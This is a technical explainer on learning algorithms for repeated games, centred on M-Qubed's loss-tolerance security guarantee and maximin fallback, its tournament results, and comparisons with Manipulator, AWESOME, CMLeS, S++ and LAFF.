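For this step, the 2005 paper relies on a lemma, stated without proof, about a random walk that is pushed back up whenever it falls below a boundary. Under the lemma, the probability that the walk is below the boundary shrinks to zero. The paper requires that the walk have no upward drift, but this allows a downward drift, which would keep returning the walk to the boundary and make the conclusion false. Crandall's dissertation instead requires that the walk have no downward drift, and offers a proof.

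That proof is informal, but there is good reason to expect crossings to become rarer. After $t$ rounds, a walk with small steps and no drift is typically at a distance proportional to $\sqrt{t}$ from its starting point. The number of pushes needed to keep it above the boundary grows at about the same rate, so pushes make up a shrinking share of all rounds. However, the theorem describes only the limit and doesn't bound how much M-Qubed can lose by a given round.

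### How secure is the 2011 version?

The permanent fallback makes the 2011 proof much shorter. Either the loss always stays below the tolerance $L^{tol}$, or it reaches $L^{tol}$ in some round. That round adds at most $v^{MM}$ to a loss that was still below $L^{tol}$, because no payoff is below 0. From then on, M-Qubed plays the maximin strategy without exploring, so its expected payoff in each round is at least $v^{MM}$ and its expected loss can't grow.

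In both cases, the expected loss is at most $L^{tol}+v^{MM}$. Dividing by the number of rounds gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\bar r(t)\right]\;\ge\; v^{MM}-\frac{L^{tol}+v^{MM}}{t}.$$

As $t$ grows, the last term shrinks to zero, so M-Qubed is secure. The proof requires a correct payoff table, but it doesn't assume that the estimates are accurate, that the other players are learning, or that they lack information about M-Qubed.

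For the prisoner's dilemma with a tolerance of 400, the bound guarantees the following average payoffs:

| Rounds played | Guaranteed expected average |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | nothing above 0 |
| 2,001 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 | 0.19 |
| 300,000 | 0.199 |

The bound guarantees nothing for the first 2,000 rounds, because no payoff can be below 0. The tolerance also lasts 2,000 rounds if M-Qubed loses 0.2 in each one. A player who always defected would be sure of 0.2 a round. M-Qubed can therefore be secure in the long run and still do very poorly in a game that ends early, and it has no information about how long the game will last.

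The wait is longer in larger games because, with two players and one round of memory, the tolerance grows with the cube of the number of actions. At $\zeta = 0.1$, it is 400 for two actions, 1,350 for three and 6,250 for five. In a five-action game with a maximin value of 0.5, the bound is uninformative for the first 12,500 rounds. *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) later cited M-Qubed as an example of the many learning algorithms that succeed only after thousands of interactions, even in simple games.

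### A test against an all-seeing opponent

To test the guarantee, Crandall and Goodrich had M-Qubed play rock, paper, scissors against a "seer". In every round, the seer knows the probability of each of M-Qubed's actions, but not which action will be chosen at random. If M-Qubed plays a single action with certainty, the seer always wins. A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. The maximin strategy is to choose each action with probability 1/3, which scores 0.5 on average even against a seer.

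At first M-Qubed earned close to 0 per round. Its payoffs improved as the fallback took effect, reaching 0.5 per round after about 3,500 rounds. This timing fits the settings, since the tolerance in this game is between 675 and 1,350 points, depending on $\zeta$, and a loss of 0.5 per round uses it up in 1,350 to 2,700 rounds.

These results are payoffs per round, averaged over 200 trials. M-Qubed doesn't win back its losses, so its average payoff since the first round recovers much more slowly than its payoff per round. If it lost as much as its tolerance allows, that average would still be only between about 0.11 and 0.31 after 3,500 rounds.

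Crandall and Goodrich also tested three variants over the same 10,000 rounds:

- The first could play only single actions. The seer exploited it for the whole game.
- The second had the reversible fallback but not the permanent one. It played the maximin strategy most of the time, but its estimates sometimes rose too high and it returned to a single action, which the seer then beat. Its average stayed below 0.5 throughout.
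- The third also lacked the permanent fallback, and it used the ordinary Q-learning update instead of Sarsa. Its estimates were less accurate, and the seer exploited it more often.

The second variant shows why a threshold on the estimates isn't enough. In this game the threshold is 10, which is also the value of the maximin strategy. The estimates therefore settle close to the threshold, and a few lucky wins can push one of them above it. The ordinary Q-learning update makes this more likely, because it uses the highest estimate as the next state's value even when M-Qubed will randomise.

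A similar test of the 2005 version used matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. A seer exploited an ordinary Q-learner indefinitely and exploited M-Qubed to some extent when M-Qubed used only the best-response rule. With the average rule or the learned mixture of the two, M-Qubed ended up playing its maximin strategy and the exploitation stopped.

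### What the permanent fallback costs

Once M-Qubed's loss reaches the tolerance, it cannot return to cooperation, however much its partner improves. Suppose this happens in the stag hunt and the partner then starts taking the risk every round. M-Qubed keeps playing safe and earns 0.75 instead of 1. The partner earns 0, so if it learns, it will soon play safe too, and both will earn 0.5 from then on.

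Crandall and Goodrich note that an unlucky run of exploratory actions could push M-Qubed's loss to the tolerance, even against an opponent whose strategy never changes. M-Qubed would then play its maximin strategy forever, although another strategy would earn more. They therefore cannot guarantee that M-Qubed learns a best response to a fixed opponent, which a single Q-learner can do under the usual conditions.

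They point out that a higher tolerance makes this failure very unlikely, and that any finite tolerance keeps M-Qubed secure. But a higher tolerance also raises the amount a hostile opponent can take. The right setting depends on which kind of opponent M-Qubed is more likely to meet, and the tolerance has to be set before the opponent's kind is known.

The 2005 version avoids permanent lock-in because both of its rules are reversible. Crandall tested it in the prisoner's dilemma against a player who cooperated 70 percent of the time, whatever M-Qubed did. M-Qubed learned the best response, which is to defect in every round and earns an average of 0.76 in the scaled game.

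## How well did M-Qubed do against other learners?

M-Qubed's security has a proof, but whether it cooperates depends on its partner, so Crandall and Goodrich had to test that by experiment. They started with self-play in ten two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, Chicken and Shapley's game. Each game lasted 300,000 rounds, and they scored the last 10,000. Their score, the "level of compromise", compares a player's average payoff $\bar r$ with the Nash bargaining solution:

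$$\ell=\frac{\bar r-v^{MM}+1}{v^{NBS}-v^{MM}+1}$$

A player scores 1 if it earns as much as the bargaining solution would give it. Poor results still score fairly high because the formula adds ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, constant mutual defection scores 0.71, and a score of 0.9 means an average payoff of only 0.46, compared with 0.6 for cooperation.

Two copies of M-Qubed playing each other scored close to 1 in nine of the ten games. Over all ten, they did better than four other algorithms did in self-play: Sarsa with random starting estimates, a no-regret learner called GIGA-WoLF, a randomised form of fictitious play, and CoLF, an optimistic Q-learner that changes its learning rate when its payoffs change suddenly.

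The gap was especially wide in the stag hunt and the "security game". In the security game, Row can guarantee itself 0.84 or take a risk by cooperating, which earns it 1 if Column also cooperates and 0 otherwise. Column earns more in that round by not cooperating. Row therefore risks 0.84 to gain 0.16, while its cooperation would raise Column's payoff from 0.33 to 0.67. Action shadowing kept the other algorithms at the safe outcome.

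M-Qubed's advantage was smaller in randomly generated games. It again scored close to 1, but randomised fictitious play did about as well when the players' interests were shared, as did CoLF when they were mixed.

### The Offset game

The one failure was in the Offset game, which has these payoffs:

| | Column plays c | Column plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row plays b** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

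A player earns something only if it tries to take the point (b for Row, d for Column) and the other player gives way. The bargaining solution is to take turns, which gives each player 0.5 on average. One round of memory is enough to follow this pattern, since each player only has to give way after winning and try to win after giving way.

Learning to take turns is harder. A player gets no reward in a round where it gives way, so the estimated value of giving way depends entirely on the estimate for the next state, where the player could win. That estimate depends on the partner giving way and on what happens a round later. With a discount factor of 0.95, taking turns is worth about 10.3 to the player who is about to win and 9.7 to the one about to give way, but neither estimate can settle at its value before the other does. Crandall and Goodrich attribute the failure to such dependencies.

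With a longer memory, both M-Qubed and Sarsa learned to take turns. The longer memory barely reduced M-Qubed's eventual payoffs in other games, but the extra states slowed learning. They also weaken the safety guarantee. Under the published formula, the loss tolerance rises from 400 points with one round of memory to 25,600 with four.

### Seventeen algorithms in twelve games

Crandall and Goodrich then ran tournaments with M-Qubed and 16 other learning algorithms, adding matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors to the ten games. They included only algorithms that don't need to know the other player's payoffs, which ruled out Manipulator and the bully strategy.

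In the round-robin tournaments, each algorithm played 300,000 rounds against every other algorithm and against a copy of itself. In the evolutionary tournaments, all 17 algorithms started with equal shares of a population. After each generation, an algorithm's share grew or shrank in proportion to how far its average payoff against the current population was above or below the population's average. An algorithm that depends on exploiting weak opponents therefore does well only until those opponents die out.

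| Game | M-Qubed's average payoff | Best other algorithm's payoff | M-Qubed's rank | M-Qubed's population share after 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-interest game | 0.984 | 0.988 | 3 | 18.3% |
| Coordination game | 0.666 | 0.938 | 11 | 0% |
| Stag hunt | 0.620 | 0.679 | 3 | 33.4% |
| Security game | 0.617 | 0.607 | 1 | 100% |
| Tricky game | 0.737 | 0.721 | 1 | 48.2% |
| Offset game | 0.163 | 0.447 | 9 | 0% |
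| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.301 | 0.297 | 1 | 1.4% |
| Battle of the sexes | 0.800 | 0.941 | 10 | 0% |
| Chicken | 0.763 | 0.920 | 8 | 35.9% |
| Shapley's game | 0.551 | 0.496 | 1 | 100% |
| Matching pennies | 0.590 | 0.558 | 1 | 38.9% |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 0.600 | 0.570 | 1 | 34.8% |
| **Average** | **0.616** | **0.600** | **1** | **34.2%** |

M-Qubed had the highest average payoff over the twelve games, slightly ahead of Sarsa at 0.600. It also had the largest average population share, at 34.2 percent, but its share varied widely between games. It took over the whole population in two games and died out in three.

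M-Qubed won the prisoner's dilemma with a payoff of 0.301, much closer to the 0.2 for mutual defection than to the 0.6 for mutual cooperation. If every pairing had ended in one of these two outcomes, M-Qubed would have cooperated with about four of the 17 algorithms, including its own copy. The same calculation for the stag hunt also gives about four. M-Qubed won by cooperating with the few willing partners and losing little to the rest.

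M-Qubed did badly in games that reward stubbornness. In the coordination game, both players get nothing unless they settle on one of two outcomes. In one, Row gets 1 and Column gets 0.5, and in the other the payoffs are swapped. A player who insists on its favourite outcome gets 1 with any partner that adapts, while taking turns would give each player 0.75. Battle of the sexes has a similar conflict, with 1 for one player and 0.67 for the other. In both games, the most successful algorithms kept playing the action with their highest possible payoff. M-Qubed is open to compromise, which is a disadvantage when most of the other players give in.

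The evolutionary results in the prisoner's dilemma also look worse for M-Qubed than its payoffs suggest. M-Qubed ended with 1.4 percent of the population, and the other 98.6 percent was S, a satisficing algorithm that keeps its action as long as the payoff meets an aspiration level that starts high. S had earned 0.294 in the round robin, slightly less than M-Qubed. But a score against 17 equally common opponents is a poor predictor of success in a population where only the successful ones remain and even a small advantage adds up over 1,000 generations.

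Overall, M-Qubed did well with strong partners. Against 13 of the 16 other algorithms, it earned more than those algorithms earned against copies of themselves. It also did better in self-play than any other algorithm.

### Why M-Qubed disappeared from competitive populations

To check that the twelve games weren't a lucky choice, Crandall and Goodrich generated 200 random games of each kind, with two to five actions. They left out one algorithm that was too slow for the larger games. M-Qubed had the highest average payoff of the remaining 16 in all three kinds:

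| Random games | M-Qubed | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Shared interests | 0.968 | 0.965 |
| Mixed interests | 0.828 | 0.805 |
| Constant-sum | 0.532 | 0.527 |

When interests were shared, M-Qubed's lead over the next five algorithms was not statistically significant. In the evolutionary tournaments, M-Qubed quickly took over the whole population when interests were mixed and ended with about 72 percent of it when they were shared.

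In constant-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, M-Qubed led at first because its memory of the last round let it exploit weaker algorithms. After about 100 generations its share began to fall, and by about 1,000 generations it had almost disappeared. The weak algorithms had died out by then, so M-Qubed mostly met strong ones such as GIGA-WoLF and lost a little to them in every game.

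The loss tolerance limits how much M-Qubed can lose in each game, but its losses can add up over generations. The highest tolerance in a five-action game is 6,250 points, or 0.021 per round over 300,000 rounds. The average payoff in a constant-sum population is 0.5, so if M-Qubed were rare and lost its full tolerance in every game, its share would shrink by about 4 percent per generation and halve in about 16 generations. With two actions, the tolerance is at most 400 points, and halving would take about 260 generations. This fits the results of separate tournaments with only two-action games, where M-Qubed kept a larger share.

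A loss that shrinks to zero in an endless game can still eliminate an algorithm when games end and new ones begin. Crandall and Goodrich suggest a smaller tolerance if the game is known to be competitive, and a high one if interests are shared or mixed. But M-Qubed is meant to play without knowing which kind of game it is in.

### Which parts did the work?

Crandall and Goodrich also tested variants of M-Qubed with parts removed or changed. In self-play over the ten games, the variant with random instead of optimistic starting estimates did worst. Removing the maximin strategy, exploring all the time, and letting the learning rate shrink each made no clear difference on its own. A variant with all three of these changes, which amounts to Sarsa with an optimistic start, did slightly worse than the full algorithm.

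They then replaced M-Qubed with each variant in the evolutionary tournaments with random games, and measured the variant's average share over 1,000 generations. Without optimism, that share was close to zero in games where the players had common or mixed interests. In constant-sum games, optimism hurt M-Qubed, because being open to compromise also exposed it to more losses.

Removing the maximin strategy halved M-Qubed's share in constant-sum games. That variant could play only single actions, so it lacked both the reversible and the permanent fallback, and the result doesn't show which mattered. Sarsa with an optimistic start and a shrinking learning rate also had no fallback, yet it did almost as well as the full algorithm in these games. The seer in the earlier test could exploit a learner without a fallback indefinitely, but ordinary learners, which can't see their opponent's strategy,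 often couldn't.

Crandall and colleagues also tested R-lopars, the close relative of M-Qubed that has no fallback, against ten other algorithms that see only their own actions and payoffs. R-lopars had the highest average payoff in the same twelve games, at 0.633, and in all three kinds of random game. It won the round robin in rock, paper, scissors, though it cannot deliberately randomise. But in the evolutionary version of that game it averaged only 7 percent of the population, against 54.7 percent for WPL, an algorithm that learns mixed strategies. WPL also slowly overtook R-lopars in random constant-sum games once the weaker algorithms had died out.

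The fallback therefore does little for a learner's average score against a broad mix of ordinary learners. It is worthwhile when the game is competitive and the opponents are good enough to exploit predictable play, either because they can see the learner's strategy or because only stronger opponents remain. In self-play tests on games with shared or mixed interests, the fallback had no clear benefit or harm.

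Optimism alone doesn't explain M-Qubed's results. CoLF is optimistic too, yet its average share was close to zero in all three kinds of random game. Crandall and Goodrich think CoLF's changing learning rate makes its estimates less accurate, so it often fails to find a best response. S is also optimistic but doesn't look for a best response, and it did worse than M-Qubed with partners that were unlikely to cooperate.

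### An outside comparison

In *Multi-agent Learning Experiments on Repeated Matrix Games*, Bouzy and Métivier (2010) tested the 2005 version of M-Qubed against 11 other players. They used random three-action games with payoffs from -9 to 9 and usually ran matches of 100,000 rounds. They repeatedly removed the weakest player and deleted everything the others had earned against it, so an algorithm could not win just by exploiting weak players.

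M-Qubed came first in games with general payoffs. It came a very close second to Exp3, a regret-minimising algorithm, both when the two players' payoffs were identical and when they were opposed. With identical payoffs, Exp3 averaged 7.340 and M-Qubed 7.318. Zawadzki and colleagues had earlier found that plain Q-learning beat many algorithms that were more complicated, though M-Qubed wasn't among those they described. In Bouzy and Métivier's main test, plain Q-learning came only ninth.

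M-Qubed ranked higher in longer matches. At 100 rounds, fictitious play and two regret-minimising methods took the first three places. With eliminations, M-Qubed led in matches longer than about 30,000 rounds. Without them, UCB, an algorithm that favours actions it has tried less often, led at 10,000 rounds. M-Qubed led at 300,000, and UCB led again at a million.

M-Qubed also did worse with more actions. Even with a million rounds, it dropped in the ranking with five actions and came sixth with 30. It has to learn 27 estimates with three actions, 125 with five and 27,000 with 30.

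Bouzy and Métivier then improved plain Q-learning with two features that M-Qubed already had: a constant learning rate, so that old results lose weight over time, and a memory of the last joint action. In million-round matches, the improved Q-learner came first with 4.19 and M-Qubed second with 4.05. The improved Q-learner had no maximin fallback, so the memory and the constant learning rate probably account for much of M-Qubed's advantage over plain Q-learning.

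The ranking changed when they tested the best algorithms in self-play on well-known games:

| Game | Best possible average | M-Qubed | Improved Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty game (-100) | 10 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Climbing game | 11 | 11.0 | 10.1 |
| Coordination game | 4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

Random games may rarely require players to risk a large loss for a good joint outcome. The penalty and climbing games do require this, and M-Qubed did clearly better in them. This fits Crandall and Goodrich's finding that M-Qubed did especially well in the stag hunt and the security game.

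In their later study, Bouzy and colleagues combined M-Qubed with UCB. In each round, S chose one of the two algorithms, which then chose the action. This combination beat both algorithms. M-Qubed came second in a league of nine and third in a league of six that included improved versions of several algorithms. This time the improved Q-learner came last, with 3.58 compared with 4.57 for M-Qubed. The default match was 100,000 rounds instead of a million, and the field was different, so the order of two good algorithms in one league isn't very reliable.

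### How long does M-Qubed take?

In their 2011 study, Crandall and Goodrich found that M-Qubed was the ninth fastest of the 17 algorithms to converge in self-play. They chose matches long enough for all 17 to finish learning. Faster algorithms tended to do better in random games with shared interests, but speed made no clear difference in the other two kinds. In a 300,000-round match, a few thousand bad rounds hardly affect the average. If sellers changed their prices every 15 minutes, a match of that length would take more than eight years.

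Crandall's 2014 study looked at shorter periods, comparing M-Qubed with seven other algorithms in 50 random three-action games. One of these algorithms, S++, chooses among a set of ready-made strategies and learning rules. M-Qubed did as well as S++ over the last 1,000 of 50,000 rounds, but earned less over the first 100 and the first 1,000. M-Qubed had an advantage over several of the faster algorithms because it doesn't use information about the other player's payoffs. Manipulator and the bully strategy earned less when Crandall made that information inaccurate.

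The largest comparison is by Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*. They tested 25 algorithms in games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. Both of M-Qubed's designers took part in the study. An earlier preprint by Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017), also titled *Cooperating with Machines*, describes the games, which cover all 144 types of two-player, two-action game in which each player strictly ranks the four outcomes. These are some of the ranks by average payoff:

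| Algorithm | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 50,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bully | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Manipulator | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| M-Qubed | 14 | 20 | 4 |
| Plain Q-learning | 17 | 17 | 7 |
| Fictitious play | 2 | 8 | 14 |

The study also ranked the algorithms on five other measures, including their worst results and their success in evolving populations. M-Qubed's average rank over all six measures was about 16 at 100 rounds, 20 at 1,000 and 4 at 50,000. Its average over all measures and game lengths was 13.2, which put it 11th, not far ahead of plain Q-learning at 14.4 and well behind S++ at 1.2.

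M-Qubed's low rank at 1,000 rounds is unsurprising because, with the 2011 settings, its optimistic estimates are meant to take about 4,000 rounds to come down in a two-action game. It is still testing whether it can get high payoffs when faster learners have already settled. At 50,000 rounds, only S++, Bully and Manipulator had higher average payoffs, and all three use information about the other player's payoffs.

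Security helped M-Qubed in the long games. At 50,000 rounds, it ranked fifth by worst result, while Bully, which tied for the highest average payoff, ranked 20th. But at 100 and 1,000 rounds, too early for the security proof to guarantee much, M-Qubed ranked only 15th and 19th by worst result.

### Two players and few actions

All these comparisons used two-player games with a single payoff table, and most used two or three actions. Only the tests by Bouzy's group were independent of M-Qubed's designers, and they used the 2005 version, which has no permanent fallback. The evidence that the 2011 version does well against other learners therefore comes from its designers.

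Crandall and Goodrich say that M-Qubed doesn't necessarily scale well to more players and actions. Each added player multiplies the number of joint actions M-Qubed has to store. With ten players and two actions each, one round of memory requires 1,024 states, and the published formula allows a loss tolerance of up to 102,400 points. At a loss of 0.2 per round, M-Qubed would reach the permanent fallback only after 512,000 rounds, longer than any match in the 2011 tournaments.

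## When should a learner switch to its fallback, and when should it return?

M-Qubed permanently stops trying to cooperate once its total loss reaches its tolerance. Other algorithms for repeated games use different signs of failure and different fallback strategies, and some return to cooperation later. Few of them are Q-learners, but they all need a rule for when to switch and when, if ever, to return.

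Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2004), set out what such an algorithm should achieve. The designer first chooses a target class, meaning the kinds of opponent against which the algorithm should do especially well. For any margin $\epsilon$ and any small probability of failure, the algorithm's average payoff then has to meet these requirements:

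- Against a member of the target class, it comes within $\epsilon$ of what a best response would earn.
- Against a copy of itself, it comes within $\epsilon$ of the payoff from a Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.
- Against anyone else, it comes within $\epsilon$ of the maximin value.

The algorithm must also reach this target within a number of rounds that grows only polynomially as $\epsilon$ and the failure probability shrink. Crandall and Goodrich's security requirement doesn't limit the number of rounds this way, but it doesn't let a learner lose $\epsilon$ per round forever.

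Powers and Shoham's first algorithm, MetaStrategy, targets opponents who draw every action from the same fixed distribution. It starts with a bully strategy and observes the response. If the other player seems to be in the target class, MetaStrategy settles on a best response to that player's past actions. Otherwise, it keeps the bully strategy if that has been working, or plays a best response to the other player's recent actions, updated each round. From then on, it regularly checks its average payoff. If the average is more than a small margin below the maximin value, it plays the maximin strategy for a while and checks again, so this fallback is reversible. MetaStrategy counts actions and doesn't use Q-learning. It also doesn't consider that the other player might reward cooperation, so two copies defect in the prisoner's dilemma and earn 0.2 each. This still meets the second requirement,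 because mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the one-shot game.

### Manipulator: bargain, best response, maximin

Manipulator, from Powers and Shoham's *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* (2005), keeps MetaStrategy's structure but targets players whose next action depends on the last $k$ rounds. It replaces the bully strategy with a bargain that gives both players more than their maximin values. If the other player doesn't follow the bargain, Manipulator holds it to its maximin value until it does.

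Such a short punishment can fail to deter defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects once and then cooperates while Manipulator punishes it earns 1 and then 0, which is less than the 1.2 it would have earned from two rounds of mutual cooperation. But if mutual cooperation gave each player only 0.45 per round, the same deviation would earn 1 instead of 0.9. Manipulator therefore has to choose a bargain that makes such deviations unprofitable.

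If the bargain fails, Manipulator plays a best response to how the other player has reacted to each recent history. If that earns too little, it falls back on the maximin strategy. In Powers and Shoham's design, it can leave this fallback when its average payoff recovers. Crandall made the fallback permanent in his tests. His version spent 150 rounds on the bargain, and after round 300 any drop below the maximin value (less a small margin) triggered the fallback.

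Powers and Shoham also tested two forms of Q-learning as alternatives. The one that used recent history as its state earned more in zero-sum games than any other method. Across all the games, however, Manipulator did better than both against every opponent. The Q-learners' advantage is that they don't need to know the payoffs in advance.

### AWESOME and CMLeS: testing hypotheses about the other player

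Manipulator evaluates a strategy by its payoffs, whereas AWESOME (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2007) tests hypotheses about what the other players are doing. The name stands for "Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium", where a stationary player keeps drawing its actions from the same distribution. AWESOME isn't a Q-learner, and it needs everyone's payoffs as input because it computes an equilibrium of the one-shot game before play starts.

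AWESOME begins with the hypothesis that all players are playing a particular equilibrium. At the end of each block of rounds, it compares how often each player chose each action with the equilibrium probabilities. If any difference is too large, it drops the hypothesis and picks an action at random, then switches only if another action would have done clearly better in the last block. Its new hypothesis is that all players are stationary, which it tests by comparing each block with the one before. If that hypothesis also fails, AWESOME discards all its history and returns to the equilibrium.

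If the blocks had a fixed length, a player who randomises would sooner or later produce a misleading sample, and AWESOME would never stop restarting. AWESOME therefore lengthens the blocks and reduces the permitted differences, at rates that leave some chance that a true hypothesis is never rejected. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that AWESOME eventually plays a best response to stationary players and converges to an equilibrium against copies of itself, in both cases with probability 1. In rock, paper, scissors against a player who chose rock 40 percent of the time and paper 60 percent, AWESOME switched from the equilibrium strategy, which earns 0.5 a round, to always playing paper, which earns 0.7.

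AWESOME's fallback protects it less than a maximin strategy would. In one equilibrium of Chicken, the learner refuses to yield and the other player yields. If AWESOME retreats to that equilibrium and the other player also refuses, AWESOME gets 0, whereas a maximin strategy would guarantee it 0.33. AWESOME's ability to start again doesn't help it cooperate either. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is both its equilibrium strategy and its best response to a partner who starts cooperating.

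*Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2010) added a maximin fallback. Its algorithm, CMLeS, starts with the same equilibrium hypothesis as AWESOME. When the hypothesis fails, CMLeS tests whether the other players are copies of itself by playing a prearranged sequence. The first time, it repeats one action $K_{max}+1$ times. The second time, it repeats the action $K_{max}$ times and then plays a different one. Copies follow the same sequence, but a player who remembers at most $K_{max}$ rounds can't tell the two occasions apart just before the last move, so it fails at least one of the tests unless it randomises. Once any player fails, CMLeS permanently drops the self-play hypothesis.

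CMLeS then estimates how many rounds the other player remembers. It keeps a separate model for each possible memory length and looks for the shortest one that longer models don't improve on. If it finds one, it uses R-Max, a reinforcement-learning method that builds a model of its environment and is optimistic about what it hasn't tried. Otherwise, it plays the maximin strategy. CMLeS repeats this choice every round, so the fallback is reversible.

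Chakraborty and Stone tested CMLeS in a three-player prisoner's dilemma with partners who defected if CMLeS had defected in any of the last five rounds. It found the right memory length after about 2,000 rounds and played almost optimally by 16,000. With partners who followed that rule only half the time and otherwise acted at random, it needed about 30,000. It has no guarantee against an opponent who knows its decision rule and plans to fool it.

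### Satisficing and S++

A satisficing player keeps its current action while the payoff meets its aspiration level, and may change it otherwise. It needs no hypotheses or payoff tables. Ray, Karandikar and colleagues (1998) studied two such players in games that include the prisoner's dilemma. The further a payoff fell short, the more likely the player was to switch, and the aspiration moved slowly towards the payoffs received. Both players cooperated most of the time when aspirations adjusted slowly enough and were only rarely disturbed at random.

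S, the satisficing algorithm that took over the population in Crandall and Goodrich's prisoner's dilemma, works on the same principle. In its simplest form, the aspiration changes by

$$\alpha \leftarrow \lambda\alpha+(1-\lambda)\,r.$$

Suppose both players start with an aspiration of 1 and $\lambda = 0.99$. While they defect against each other, their aspirations fall towards 0.2, passing 0.6 after 69 rounds. While both aspirations are between 0.6 and 0.2, only mutual cooperation satisfies both players. If they happen to cooperate in the same round, they keep cooperating. Against a partner who always defects, a player's aspiration keeps falling until 0.2 satisfies the player, who then settles on defection.

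The aspiration serves the same purpose as optimistic initialisation in Q-learning, but the learner keeps one number instead of a value for each action. Stimpson and Goodrich (2003), in *Learning to Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, extended the method to more players and actions. Their learners usually reached an outcome where no other outcome would have been better for everyone, and against selfish players they reached the one-shot equilibrium. Satisficing can also stop too early. Crandall found that S didn't learn to defect against a partner who acted at random in the prisoner's dilemma, although defecting would have earned it more.

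S++ applies aspirations to whole strategies, which Crandall calls experts. In the prisoner's dilemma it has twelve. Some are "leaders", which propose an arrangement and punish deviations, and the rest are "followers", which go along with an arrangement, play a best response, or play the maximin strategy. Each expert has a potential, roughly the payoff it would bring if the other player responded favorably. S++ considers only experts whose potential is at least its current aspiration, so it begins with those with the highest potential and admits the others as its aspiration falls. The expert it chooses may involve learning, but S++ itself isn't Q-learning.

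The leaders limit losses by keeping an account of how much their partner has gained by deviating. Suppose the proposal is mutual cooperation and the partner defects, gaining 0.4. The leader adds a penalty of 0.1, so the account stands at 0.5. While the account is above zero, the leader defects. Each round of mutual defection gives the partner 0.4 less than cooperation would, so two such rounds clear the account, and the leader cooperates again. A partner who always defects gets 1, 0.2 and 0.2 in every three rounds, or 0.47 on average, less than the 0.6 it would get from cooperating.

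The leader earns only 0.13 a round against such a partner. If S++ started with an aspiration of 0.6 and stayed with this leader, its aspiration would fall to 0.2 after just under 200 rounds, and the maximin strategy would become available. As a last resort, S++ also has a fallback adapted from M-Qubed's. If it ever falls more than 100 points behind its maximin value, it plays the maximin strategy for the rest of the game. With this leader, S++ would fall behind by 0.07 points a round, so reaching that limit would take 1,500 rounds. Crandall reports that the fallback often never took effect and usually made little difference when it did.

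Most of the benefit came from restricting the choice of experts. Algorithms that sampled all the experts early on changed their behaviour so often that their partners couldn't adapt to it. In Crandall's tests, inaccurate information about the other player's payoffs hurt Manipulator but barely affected S++. He suggests this is because S++ can propose many arrangements, while Manipulator has only one, and because S++ can return to a strategy that failed earlier. The experiment didn't separate the effects of these two differences.

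### LAFF: a test for exploitation

A learner that measures its losses only against its maximin value can miss serious exploitation. Suppose it always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, while its partner cooperates in one round out of three. The learner averages 0.2, so its measured loss never builds up, while the partner averages 0.87. S++ has a related weakness, because its followers give in to a bully if that is the best response.

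DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, designed LAFF ("Lead and Follow Fairly") to remove the incentive to exploit it. LAFF knows both players' payoffs, and both players see a shared random signal, which they can use to take turns. Its standard of fairness is the egalitarian bargaining solution, the outcome that makes the smaller of the two players' gains as large as possible:

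$$\max_{(u_1,u_2)}\;\min\left\{u_1-v_1^{MM},\;u_2-v_2^{MM}\right\}.$$

In the prisoner's dilemma this is mutual cooperation, as it was under the Nash bargaining solution. LAFF also has to be able to enforce the outcome with a punishment of at most $K$ rounds. If the other player can gain $g$ by deviating, this requires

$$K\left(u_2-v_2^{MM}\right)\;\ge\; g+\epsilon.$$

Here the partner's gain is $g = 1-0.6 = 0.4$, and each round of punishment lowers its payoff by 0.4. One round would only cancel the gain, so LAFF needs two.

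LAFF measures its regret, the gap between its total payoff and a benchmark, against a different benchmark for each class of opponent. The values in the last column assume punishments of up to two rounds:

| Opponent | Benchmark for LAFF | Value in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded memory: follows a fixed rule based on the last $K$ rounds | What a best response earns | Depends on the rule |
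| Follower that accepts any enforceable bargain | The bargain that is best for LAFF | About 0.73 |
| Follower that insists on its fair share | The egalitarian solution | 0.6 |
| Adversarial: may do anything | The maximin value | 0.2 |

To get 0.73, LAFF would defect in almost a third of the rounds while the follower always cooperated and averaged 0.4. A follower with no standard of fairness would accept this because it would get only 0.2 by refusing.

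LAFF goes through its experts in a fixed order, from the highest target to the lowest. It first tries to follow the other player, then bully it, follow again with a lower target, lead it to the fair outcome, follow once more, and finally play the maximin strategy. LAFF moves to the next expert when its average payoff is below the current target by more than a margin for bad luck, and it never goes back. DiGiovanni and Tewari call this optimism, since LAFF assumes the most profitable kind of opponent until the results rule it out.

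The followers start as a form of Q-learning called Optimistic Q-learning, so LAFF is a Q-learner for part of the time. They also contain the main test for exploitation. At regular intervals, LAFF compares its average payoff $\bar r$ over the $\tau$ rounds since the current expert took over with its own fairness threshold $V$, and it concludes that the other player is exploiting it if

$$\bar r \;<\; V-\frac{R_Q(\tau)}{\tau}.$$

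$R_Q(\tau)$ bounds how much a Q-learner could lose in $\tau$ rounds just because it is still learning. It grows roughly as $\tau^{2/3}$, so the bound per round halves when $\tau$ is eight times as large. A high average loss therefore counts as normal early on but as evidence of exploitation later.

If the test is positive, LAFF stops learning and enforces the fair outcome. It plays its part of that outcome but punishes the other player for any deviation in the last few rounds (two in the prisoner's dilemma). It doesn't punish deviations from before it began enforcing. The maximin expert also has a test, which is based on the other player's payoff. If the other player is getting more than about its fair share while LAFF plays safe, LAFF enforces the fair outcome for the rest of the game.

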